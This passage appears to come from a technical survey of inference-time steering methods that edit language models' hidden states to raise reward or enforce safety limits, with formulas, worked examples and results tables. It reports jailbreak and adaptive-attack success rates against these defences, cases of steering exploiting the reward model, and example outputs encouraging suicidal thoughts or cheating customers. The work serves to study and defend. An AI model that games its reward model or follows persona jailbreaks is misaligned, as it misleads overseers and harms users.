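- Controlled decoding scores candidate next tokens and adds the scores to their probabilities. One version scores them with the full reward model, which works only if both models split text into tokens in the same way, so it has no result for Falcon. The other uses a value function like RE-Control's.

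GPT-4 then compared the model's response with the one people had preferred on each of 300 prompts, with the two responses in random order. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 scored the model's response higher.

| Method | Vicuna: win rate | Vicuna: reward | Falcon: win rate | Falcon: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 57.6% | 5.89 | 42.3% | 3.44 |
| Prompting | 66.0% | 5.91 | 52.3% | 4.01 |
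| Fixed vector | 64.3% | 5.91 | 52.6% | 3.45 |
| Controlled decoding, reward model | 72.3% | 5.46 | – | – |
| Controlled decoding, value function | 74.6% | 6.11 | 49.6% | 4.40 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.21 | 58.0% | 3.51 |
| Controlled decoding, value function, with prompting | 74.3% | 6.12 | 51.6% | 3.62 |
| RE-Control with prompting | 80.3% | 6.27 | 62.6% | 4.08 |

RE-Control has the highest win rate on both models, but some of its leads are too small to mean much. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a margin of error of about five points either way. The lead over controlled decoding on Vicuna, 75.6% against 74.6%, is only three prompts, well within that margin. The practical difference between the two methods on Vicuna is speed, since controlled decoding took far longer to run.

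The margin of error for the gap between two win rates is seven or eight points, assuming the two sets of judgements are independent. RE-Control beat the fixed vector by 11.3 points on Vicuna, which is outside that margin, and by 5.4 on Falcon, which is inside it. (The preprint's text gives 11.7 and 9.7 points, which does not match its own table.) Its lead over prompting was also outside the margin on Vicuna, at 9.6 points, and inside it on Falcon, at 5.7. The case for RE-Control is strongest when it is added to a good prompt, where it gained 14.3 points on Vicuna and 10.3 on Falcon over prompting alone, both clearly more than chance.

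RE-Control may combine better with prompting than controlled decoding does because an edit shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary at once, while controlled decoding chooses among only ten candidates in these experiments. This explanation is more likely than Kong and colleagues' suggestion that editing hidden states is more flexible than changing token probabilities. Greater flexibility can't be the reason here, because an edit to the pre-logit state affects only the token probabilities, and a state with a few thousand entries allows fewer combinations of changes than adjusting tens of thousands of logits one by one.

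Reward and win rate rank the methods differently. On Falcon, controlled decoding reached the highest reward, 4.40, but GPT-4 preferred its responses less often than those of the model that was only prompted. Kong and colleagues suspect that controlled decoding exploited the reward model. RE-Control raised Falcon's reward by only 0.07, while prompting with the one added sentence raised it by 0.57. On Vicuna, controlled decoding with the reward model itself produced a lower average reward than no control.

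GPT-4's verdicts also need some care, because its instructions listed level of detail among the criteria. When a user wants a concealed gun, partly for criminal purposes, the unedited and the steered Vicuna both refuse, but the steered model adds a paragraph of legal and safety advice. GPT-4 will probably rate the steered refusal higher for its detail, although the unedited one is no less safe.

To test the value function on unfamiliar prompts, Kong and colleagues applied the one trained on HH-RLHF to HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. They evaluated the responses only with GPT-4, since the reward model would not be accurate on such data, and compared each response with the unedited model's because the dataset has no reference answers. On both models, RE-Control with prompting had a higher win rate than any other method, including those that used the same prompting. They show this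 result in a chart without giving the numbers. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation because HH-RLHF already contains many harmful requests.

### When the edit grows too large

In the last row of the bank example, 30 updates make "is" almost certain. With a real vocabulary, a controller that pushes this hard can force the same few tokens at every position. Kong and colleagues looked for this failure by varying the step size and the number of updates on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with Vicuna. The reward rose and then fell as the step size increased. With more updates it rose, fell and rose again, which they interpret as the search moving from one local optimum to another.

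They also tracked two measures of text quality. Coherence is the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the prompt and the response, which are vectors that represent meaning. Diversity is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences in a response. A normal Vicuna response scores about 0.82 on diversity, while a single word repeated 128 times would score about one in two million. Large steps or many updates caused oversteering, in which both measures fell almost to zero. The reward alone is a poor guide to when oversteering begins.

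Kong and colleagues use the usual safeguard of choosing the settings on a validation set, but they select for the highest sum of coherence, diversity and average reward, so a large gain in reward can outweigh a loss of quality. For the unedited Vicuna, coherence and diversity add up to 1.38, and neither can fall much below zero. The reward has no such limit, so a setting that raised it by 1.5 would be chosen even if the text had collapsed completely. This didn't happen because the gain they obtained was only 0.3, but it could happen with a reward model that uses a wider scale.

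The method also depends on an accurate reward model. For the final version of their work, Kong and colleagues added tests on SHP, a collection of Reddit questions with pairs of answers that users had rated. They first used a public reward model, but later found it unreliable and replaced it. The controller itself would not have revealed the problem, because a value function can be trained just as easily on a bad reward.

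### Learning from preference pairs

Although HH-RLHF and SHP consist of pairs of responses, RE-Control's value function never sees the pairs. It learns only from the scores of the model's own responses. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep the controller as it is and add two terms to the training loss of the value function. Both use its prediction at the end of a response:

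L_margin = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

L_regulariser = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

The margin term penalises the network for ranking a pair in the wrong order. If the network gives the preferred response 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so this term doesn't limit how large the gap can become. The regulariser counters this by pulling the value of the model's own response towards that of the preferred one. It does so even when the reward model rates the model's response much lower, which conflicts with the original regression loss.

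The regulariser still seems to help. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, the margin term alone raised the average reward but lowered the win rate with all three judges, a typical sign of exploiting the reward model. Adding the regulariser brought the win rates above RE-Control's. The regulariser alone gave no consistent gain.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested the full version on 1,000 prompts per dataset, with Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3, an 8-billion-weight model based on Llama 3.1. The judges were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Each cell gives RE-Control's win rate, then Pref-CTRL's.

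| Dataset and model | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 66.8% → 73.5% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 53.5% → 53.7% |
| SHP, Hermes-3 8B | 79.8% → 80.4% | 74.8% → 76.4% | 60.9% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 81.9% → 82.9% | 85.4% → 85.6% | 73.3% → 74.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 8B | 85.5% → 85.7% | 84.0% → 84.3% | 73.1% → 73.6% |

All twelve differences favour Pref-CTRL, and the average reward rose in all four settings as well, so the improvement is probably real. It is also small. Only two of the twelve exceed two points, and the largest, 6.7 points according to the Llama judge, shrinks to 0.2 when GPT-5.1 judges the same responses. Ashrafi and colleagues mark eleven of the twelve as statistically significant, including three of 0.2 points. But 0.2 points is two prompts in 1,000, and no test on wins alone could find that significant. (A test on the judges'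 underlying scores might.)

Ashrafi and colleagues reran RE-Control with the official code, so the same table is a partial independent check on the method. They did not report results for the unedited models, however, so the table can't confirm how much RE-Control improves on them. Their examples also show that an average win rate of around 80% can hide harmful responses. In one, a mechanic wants more ways to cheat his customers. The model refuses under Pref-CTRL, whereas under RE-Control it suggests charging them for a new transmission when the car needs only an oil change.

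When Ashrafi and colleagues applied their value functions to two datasets absent from training, PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar, Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control by about two points on each. They also compared Pref-CTRL on HH-RLHF with Hermes-3 against CAST, a simpler method that adds a steering vector only when the prompt meets a condition. CAST scored slightly higher with the Llama judge (86.0% against 85.7%) and the GPT judge (74.7% against 73.6%), but lower with the DeepSeek judge (79.9% against 84.3%). When requests are either plainly harmful or plainly harmless, deciding once whether to steer may work nearly as well as deciding at every token.

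### Aiming at a chosen score

Maximising a reward makes sense for harmlessness but not for length or complexity, where more is not always better. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, give the controller a setpoint instead. Three of them also worked on RE-Control. They rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1, let the user choose a target τ, and replace the ascent on V with a descent on the squared error:

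h ← h − α·∇(V(h) − τ)²

By the chain rule, this edit equals −2α·(V(h) − τ)·∇V(h). The error V(h) − τ is a new factor compared with RE-Control's update. With a target of 0.5, the edit lowers a predicted score of 0.8, raises a score of 0.3 with a step two-thirds as large for the same gradient, and is zero at a score of 0.5. This is the proportional controller from the formality example, with the value function providing the measurement. The updates stop when the prediction stays within 0.0001 of the target, so there is no fixed n. For several attributes, the value function returns one score for each, and the controller adds up the squared errors.

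Zhang and colleagues also change the training target, using a method called TD(λ). This λ is unrelated to the penalty on large edits. The target for each state is a weighted average of all later predictions and the final score, rather than the next prediction alone. They set λ to 0.9, so the final score has a weight of about 39% ten tokens before the end and almost none a hundred tokens before it. Information about the outcome therefore travels back several tokens at a time instead of one.

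Each response to a prompt from HelpSteer2, a general dataset, gets a score from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Code-UltraFeedback has five similar attributes for programming. A response succeeds only if all five scores match the target, and the test includes only prompts where the unedited model missed the target. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.2-3B. MAT-Steer, the strongest alternative method on most targets, learns a separate steering vector for each attribute.

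| Dataset and target | Prompting | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | Targeted control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| HelpSteer2: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| HelpSteer2: 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Code: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.8% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Code: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| Code: 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

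Targeted control comes first in every row. Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 5.1 times over the best baseline, but that ratio matches the comparison with prompting in the fifth row. The best baseline in that row is MAT-Steer, and the improvement over it is 1.8 times. The ranking was similar on Phi-4-mini, the other model they tested, although they report slightly different success rates for that model in two places.

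A success rate of 8% is better than it sounds, because a response has to hit all five attributes at once. A method that hit each attribute 60% of the time independently would hit all five only 7.8% of the time. But part of the 8% is luck. Because the test starts with responses that miss the target, any method that changes them will turn some into hits. RE-Control pushes in one direction and has no target to stop at, yet it reached the first target 5.4% of the time. Aiming at the target added 2.6 points, or about eleven prompts.

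The average distance to the target is more informative. For the first HelpSteer2 target, the five errors add up to 2.19 points without control and 2.16 with it, so the controller barely helps. For the code target of all 2s, it clearly helps, reducing the total from 2.95 to 1.95. In both cases the controller edits until the predicted scores match the target, but this does not guarantee that the response will score as predicted. We would expect this if some edits change the value function's prediction more than they change the text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their value function is only a proxy for the reward model and may miss some of its nuances.

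A setpoint seems to make the choice of step size matter less. When Zhang and colleagues varied the step size from 0.001 to 0.1, the success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0%, whereas RE-Control's reward fell once the steps became too large. A controller that stops at its target has less chance to oversteer, but a controller with little effect would also be insensitive to its settings.

Repeating the procedure helped more than tuning it. Zhang and colleagues showed the model its previous response, had it answer the same question again and steered the new answer towards the same target. On HelpSteer2, with a target of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, the total number of successes reached nearly 80 after three rounds, while RE-Control and prompting stopped improving after two. Repeating the procedure adds a second feedback loop in which each step is a complete response.

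A controller with a setpoint is also useful for exploring trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues studied the trade-off between coherence and complexity by looking for responses that no other response beat on both attributes. They set the controller's targets in the gaps between the best responses they already had. This yielded 69 unbeaten responses, compared with 45 from a grid search and 29 from the unedited model. They then fine-tuned a model on responses steered this way, so that it could produce similar trade-offs without steering.

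Every method still fails almost every time on the rarer combinations. On the code target 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, which requires some qualities to be higher than others, targeted control succeeded 2.8% of the time and no other method exceeded 2.1%. Attributes such as good style and readable code tend to rise and fall together, and an edit that can only shift the odds of the next token may be unable to change one without the other.

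## Keeping hidden states inside a learned safe region

RE-Control edits the hidden state at every token, even when the response is going well. A controller that enforces a safety limit can instead edit the state only when it leaves, or is about to leave, a safe region. The designer has to learn the boundary of this region from examples, as Soatto and colleagues argued in the case of toxic text.

### The smallest correction for one linear limit

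The simplest boundary is flat. Let the limit be w·x ≤ b, where x is the hidden state. If x breaks the limit, the smallest edit that restores it moves x straight back to the boundary:

x′ = x − ((w·x − b) / ‖w‖²)·w

If w = (3, 4), b = 5 and x = (2, 1), then w·x is 10, which is 5 above the limit, and ‖w‖² is 25. The edit subtracts 5/25 = 0.2 times w, which moves the state to (1.4, 0.2), on the boundary. The edit has length 1, and no shorter edit reaches the boundary. A state at (1, 0) already satisfies the limit, so the controller does nothing.

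In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) apply this correction inside a transformer, layer by layer. For each layer they train a linear probe to predict the score that an external classifier gives a text, such as the probability that it is toxic. The user then chooses a permitted range. The probe's probability is the sigmoid of w·x, so capping the probability at p means capping w·x at ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −5.3 for p = 0.005, the value they used most. The controller checks the newest token at every layer after the eighth, because each layer can carry the state back across the boundary. Finding the smallest total edit over all layers would require a slow optimisation at every token, so they minimise the edit at each layer separately.

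In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, the edited states scored inside the chosen range every time. This is mathematically guaranteed because the same probe determines the edit and measures the result, so the method has to be judged by the text the models generate. Lowering the range's upper limit made toxic or negative continuations steadily less common, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them. Control covered the whole range only in a third task, switching the output from English to Spanish.

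Probe accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for language, about 90% accurate for toxicity and a little over 80% accurate for sentiment, yet sentiment was easier to control than toxicity. A probe can find a direction that correlates with toxicity but that later layers don't use to produce it.

### Capping one direction: the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the same correction for a single direction. (Several of them work at Anthropic.) They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average hidden state for each role. The Assistant Axis is the mean hidden state of the model's default persona minus the mean over the roles. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the amount of a hidden state along this axis:

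h ← h − min(v·h − τ, 0)·v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and v·h is 3, the edit adds 2v. If v·h is 6, the minimum is zero and the state does not change.

Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values in their recordings, which is about the average for the default Assistant. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

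That is a good result for such a simple edit, although a 60% reduction from 65% still leaves a rate of about 26%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They also checked individual conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this behavior.

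The floor keeps the model close to the Assistant persona, which does not necessarily keep it harmless. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on this axis, but the model answers harmful questions more often after playing a demon than after playing an angel. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

### Barrier functions

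A flat boundary may be too crude for something as varied as harmful text. Control barrier functions allow boundaries of any smooth shape. Such a function, B(h), is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the linear limit above, B(x) = b − w·x. B qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, some control input satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −α·B(h)

where α is a positive number. Suppose that α is 0.5. At B = 4, the state may approach the boundary at a rate of up to 2, at B = 1 only at a rate of 0.5, and at B = 0 it may not approach at all. A state that starts inside therefore never leaves. At B = −4, outside the region, B has to rise at a rate of at least 2, so the state heads back.

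Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply this condition to language models with their method, BarrierSteer. For training, they use 320 of the 400 harmful behaviours in HarmBench. They elicit responses from the model with nine kinds of jailbreak, and a classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe. Every token's hidden state at layer 20 gets the label of the whole response. These labels are coarse, since even the word "the" in a harmful answer counts as unsafe. The process yields about 2.75 million labelled states per model.

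Next they train several small networks, B₁ to B_K, usually four, each with five layers. With [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0, the loss is

Σ_safe Σ_k [−B_k(h)]₊ + λ·Σ_unsafe [min_k B_k(h) + ε]₊

The first term penalises any network that gives a safe state a negative value. The second penalises an unsafe state unless at least one network gives it a value below −ε. The safe region is therefore the set of states that all the networks accept.

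The controller treats the step from the previous token's hidden state to the current one as the state's velocity, and finds the smallest change to this velocity that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the state moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 1) under the earlier linear limit, with α = 0.1. B falls by 6.5, from 1.5 to −5. The condition requires B to rise by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 instead, so the controller must raise B by 7. It subtracts 7/25 of w from the current state, which moves it to (1.16, −0.12), where B is 2. If the previous state had also been outside the safe region, at B = −4, the correction would have raised B only to −3.5.

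A barrier condition can slow a hidden state down as it nears the boundary of the safe region, but BarrierSteer doesn't use this part of the theory. Its published algorithm edits the state only when at least one network gives a negative value. It still makes the correction before the model samples the next token.

### Combining several limits

With many limits the exact correction is slow to compute, so Tran and colleagues merge them into one function:

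B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln Σ_k exp(−κ·B_k(h))

B is a smooth version of the minimum of the B_k and never exceeds it, so if B is positive, every B_k is positive too. For two limits with values 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.69 at κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 at κ = 10.

They tested it on Qwen2-1.5B by training a separate network for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. The unedited model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. That rate fell to an average of 4.7% with one network at a time and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. Replacing the networks with linear classifiers gave 2.9%, so the networks' curved boundaries seem to help.

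The merged result depends on an extremely small κ of 0.01. At that value, 14 limits of modest size combine to about −264, since ln 14 divided by 0.01 is 264, and the controller pushes as hard as if the state were far outside the region. With κ between 2 and 50, where the formula is much closer to a true minimum, harmful answers rose to between 7.6% and 9.0%, worse than with a single network. On Gemma-2-9B, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71% to 44%. Part of the merged limit's success may therefore come from how hard the controller pushes, and the results for the 14 categories do not measure the effect on harmless answers. Combining limits does appear to work, though, since computing the exact correction for all 14 gave 1.8% harmful answers.

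### BarrierSteer against projection

The closest earlier method is SaP, by Chen, As and Krause (2025). It learns a region with 30 flat faces and projects unsafe states back into it with 100 steps of gradient descent per token. Tran and colleagues trained both methods on the same data and tested them on the 80 held-out behaviours. Each cell in the table gives the figures for the unedited model, SaP and BarrierSteer, in that order. The adaptive attack, which does not appear in the training data, searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

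| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0% | 70 / 67 / 53% | 28 / 33 / 32% | 74.2 / 73.7 / 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8% | 74 / 70 / 20% | 20 / 16 / 21% | 64.2 / 64.7 / 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3% | 72 / 76 / 2% | 42 / 39 / 43% | 20.9 / 20.9 / 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7% | 62 / 63 / 25% | 28 / 29 / 29% | 24.9 / 12.6 / 13.0% |

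BarrierSteer reduces the success rate of the nine known attacks to nearly zero, and MMLU scores stay within two points of the unedited models'. This protection depends on more than detecting when to steer, since 18.2% of attacks on Gemma still succeeded when the same networks served only as a trigger for a fixed steering vector.

The adaptive attack is harder to defend against. SaP offers almost no protection, and BarrierSteer's protection ranges from excellent on Llama to poor on Gemma, where the attack's success rate also varied by 23 points between runs.

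The exception on utility is Qwen's mathematics score, which fell by half. BarrierSteer may not be the cause. Qwen also scored between 12% and 13% with SaP, a fixed vector, directional ablation, and BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength. Since four such different edits had the same effect, something in their shared set-up is a more likely cause.

The strength α also needs tuning for each model. Tran and colleagues write that they used 0.01 for this comparison, but the figures for three of the four models match their results for 0.1. On Ministral, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time at 0.01, 20% at 0.1 and 11% at 0.2. But at 0.2, the model refused 68% of harmless prompts and solved only 10% of the mathematics problems.

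BarrierSteer's clearest advantage is speed. On an H200 graphics processor, it takes 2.4 milliseconds to correct each steered token, compared with 191 for SaP, because it uses a formula, whereas SaP takes 100 steps of descent. The gap is smaller for whole responses, since most of the time goes into running the model. On one set of prompts, Qwen took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

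### Predicting a crossing before it happens

A hidden state can be harmless now and still lead to an insult ten words later. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) try to detect such states. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which a system will eventually enter a failure region.

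They define failure with a classifier for offensive language. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, the safety margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, and the text has failed once ℓ is zero or less. A value function, as in RE-Control, then predicts the future from the current hidden state, but it predicts the lowest margin still to come rather than the final score:

V(z_t) = min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}))

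Suppose the margins over four steps are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. A prediction of the final margin would be 0.1 from the start. V is −0.2 from the start, which correctly indicates that the text will turn offensive before the response ends. In training, Karnik and Bansal blend this rule with a 1% weight on the current margin. They also train a simpler version that predicts only the final margin.

The controller does nothing while V is above a chosen threshold. Once V drops to that threshold, it samples random edits up to a maximum length R and applies the one with the highest predicted V.

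When used as an alarm, the full version flagged 98.5% of unsafe responses from Llama2-7b and correctly passed 75.0% of safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Because most responses are safe, the full version's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. About 14% of Llama's responses to BeaverTails, one of the three test sets, were unsafe. At that rate, the full version would raise about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones per 1,000 responses.

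Karnik and Bansal state that the full version anticipates harmful text 7 to 10 tokens in advance. However, they report where in the response the first alarm occurs, on average between the 7th and 12th token, and not how many tokens later the offensive words appear. In some examples, the alarm does come before an insult.

The steering tests used five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. The first three columns give the share of safe responses to prompts that had produced offensive responses without steering. The last column gives results on all prompts, first for the unedited model and then for BRT-Align.

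| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% | 92.0 → 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% | 90.1 → 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% | 92.5 → 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% | 96.1 → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% | 98.1 → 98.3% |

BRT-Align did best on every model, and it was faster than both alternatives because it samples edits instead of following gradients. But the comparison favours it, because Karnik and Bansal scored the results with the same classifier that defines failure. They also chose the threshold and R on the BeaverTails test set, though they tuned RE-Control there too.

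The edits can also be large. For Qwen2-1.5B, R is set to 100, although the longest hidden state at that layer has a length of 80. An edit that large can replace the state altogether, and the output sometimes reads as if it had. Llama2-7b continued the prompt "Regardless of your current feelings, how would" with a question about a child who had been raped. With BRT-Align, the question became how one would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier correctly labels this as inoffensive, but it makes little sense. On the prompts that needed steering, coherence was lower with BRT-Align than with RE-Control for all five models.

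### What the guarantees cover

LiSeCo guarantees that after each edit, the probe's score at that layer lies in the permitted range. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that this guarantee applies to the generated text only if the probe is right about every state the model can reach, and they accept that this is rarely the case.

BarrierSteer includes a theorem that a state inside the learned region stays there and one outside moves towards it, provided that the merged function B is smooth and the difference between successive tokens describes the local movement of the hidden state well. Tran and colleagues say in their appendix that this is not a worst-case safety guarantee, and that a single correction is not certain to bring a state inside. The theorem also describes a state that moves only as the controller directs. But in Llama-2-7B, 12 more layers process the edited state before the model picks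 a token, and the next token's hidden state comes from a new pass through the network.

In BRT-Align, the "worst case" is the worst moment of a single continuation, the one produced when the model always picks its most likely token. A chatbot that samples its tokens can produce other continuations, which the value function doesn't cover.

These results concern the learned boundary, not harm itself, and the controller enforces that boundary even if it is wrong. Suppose the true limit is 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5, but training produces 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 5. For the state (0, 1.5), the learned sum is 4.5, so the controller makes no edit and the guarantee holds, but the true sum is 6 and the state is unsafe. A probe that is right 90% of the time makes such mistakes regularly, and the controller does not correct unsafe states that the probe accepts.

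The tests can also miss these errors. In each of BarrierSteer, BRT-Align, and LiSeCo's toxicity and sentiment tasks, the automatic scorer that labelled the training data also judged the steered text. If the scorer overlooks some kind of harm, the controller learns to permit it and the evaluation counts it as safe. Lu and colleagues built their axis without harm labels, and found 92% agreement between their judge and a human on 200 responses.

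Unfamiliar inputs cause further errors, because the boundary was fitted to other data. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered Gemma from English to Spanish, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.91 on familiar text, 0.61 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The averages on code were much higher for Llama (0.89) and Mistral (0.93), so a boundary that transfers well to new data in one model may not in another.

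Activation capping has the same weakness. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares Qwen3-32B's default hidden states in other languages with the capping thresholds for English, and finds that the English thresholds do not transfer. If ordinary responses in a language fall below the English threshold, capping changes answers that needed no correction. If they fall well above it, the model can drift far from its usual persona before capping has any effect.

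## Optimising the edit for one prompt while staying close to the original model

The quality of a learned safe region depends on the examples used to learn it. A controller can instead use an edit that raises the reward while changing the original model's output as little as possible. This limits oversteering and doesn't require labelling hidden states as safe or unsafe, but it needs a measure of how much an edit changes the output. RE-Control's objective uses the squared length of the edit, ‖u‖², which is a poor measure of that change.

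### Length and effect

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the edit acts directly on their logits. KL divergence measures the change in the output:

KL = Σ q_i · ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i are the original probabilities and q_i the edited ones. The result is zero if the two are identical.

| Logit raised by 1 | Length of edit | New probabilities | KL divergence | Quadratic approximation |
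|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.961, 0.035, 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Second | 1 | 0.779, 0.212, 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.041 |
| Third | 1 | 0.885, 0.088, 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| All three | 1.73 | unchanged | 0 | 0 |

Raising the second logit changes the output seven times as much as raising the third, although both edits have length 1. The longest edit in the table has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

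The last column approximates the KL divergence by half the variance of the logit changes under the original probabilities. If the second logit rises by 1, the change is 1 with probability 0.09 and 0 otherwise. The variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082, and half of that is 0.041. The approximation is easy to compute but is accurate only for small edits. In the table it is much too low for the second logit and much too high for the first. If the second logit rises by only 0.1, the approximation gives 0.00041, close to the true value of 0.00043.

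An edit u to the pre-logit state changes the logits by W·u, so the approximation becomes

KL ≈ ½ · uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

F is the Fisher information matrix. It puts a large penalty on directions that change the probabilities a lot, and no penalty on directions that shift all logits equally.

### Best-of-N

With KL divergence as the price of an edit, the controller should maximise

E[R] − λ·KL(edited model ‖ original model)

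where both terms refer to whole responses. If the controller could choose any distribution over responses, the best one would multiply each response's original probability by exp(R/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the model gives a poor answer, with a score of 1, 90% of the time and a good one, with a score of 4, 10% of the time. At λ = 1, the ideal distribution contains the good answer 69% of the time, and at λ = 3 only 23%. For a real model, computing this distribution would mean scoring every possible response.

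Best-of-N sampling is a simple substitute for optimising the edit. The unedited model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the original model's is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is about 4.5 for 256 responses and 5.9 for 1,024. It grows slowly because choosing among N responses can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. The paper also shows that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as scored by the same reward model.

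Best-of-N draws every candidate from the unedited model, so it does not cause the garbled text that large edits can produce. It can still exploit the reward model by selecting the response whose score is most inflated. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version that selects a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. The results support taking the top-scoring response when the reward model is accurate and using the softer version when it is not.

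Best-of-N also wastes information, because it doesn't use the scores of earlier responses to improve later ones. Two steering methods use those scores to edit the hidden states for the next batch of responses.

### Planning with random edits

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, adapted a sampling method from control engineering. Their version, AISP, needs a reward model but no value function and no training. For each prompt it works as follows:

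1. It draws 32 sequences of random vectors, with one vector per token position, around a mean sequence u that starts at zero.
2. The model writes a response for each sequence, adding the vectors to its pre-logit states. It always takes the likeliest token, so the responses differ only because of the vectors.
3. The reward model scores the responses. AISP replaces u with a weighted average of the 32 sequences, with weights proportional to exp(R/λ) and a correction that pulls u towards zero.
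4. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses.

If three responses score 1, 2 and 4 and λ is 1, their weights in the first round are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. As λ shrinks, all the weight goes to the best response, and a single round of AISP becomes Best-of-N with randomly edited candidates.

The vectors depend on a token's position and not on the text, so control within a response is open loop. Feedback comes between rounds, when the scores change the plan for the next batch.

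AISP's objective includes a KL divergence between two distributions of random vectors, not two distributions of text. This divergence equals the sum of the squared lengths ‖u(t)‖² divided by twice the variance of the noise, so AISP also penalises the length of the vectors u(t). In practice the penalty is very weak, because the tuned settings multiply the pull towards zero by 0.001 or less.

Kanai and colleagues tested AISP on SHP and HH-RLHF with three models of 4 to 8 billion weights and two reward models, which makes twelve settings. In all twelve, its average reward was higher than standard Best-of-N's with 1,024 samples, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. They describe the improvement as up to about 40%, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. With half as many samples, AISP led in only seven settings, tied in two and lost in three. It tends to start behind Best-of-N and overtake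 it in later rounds.

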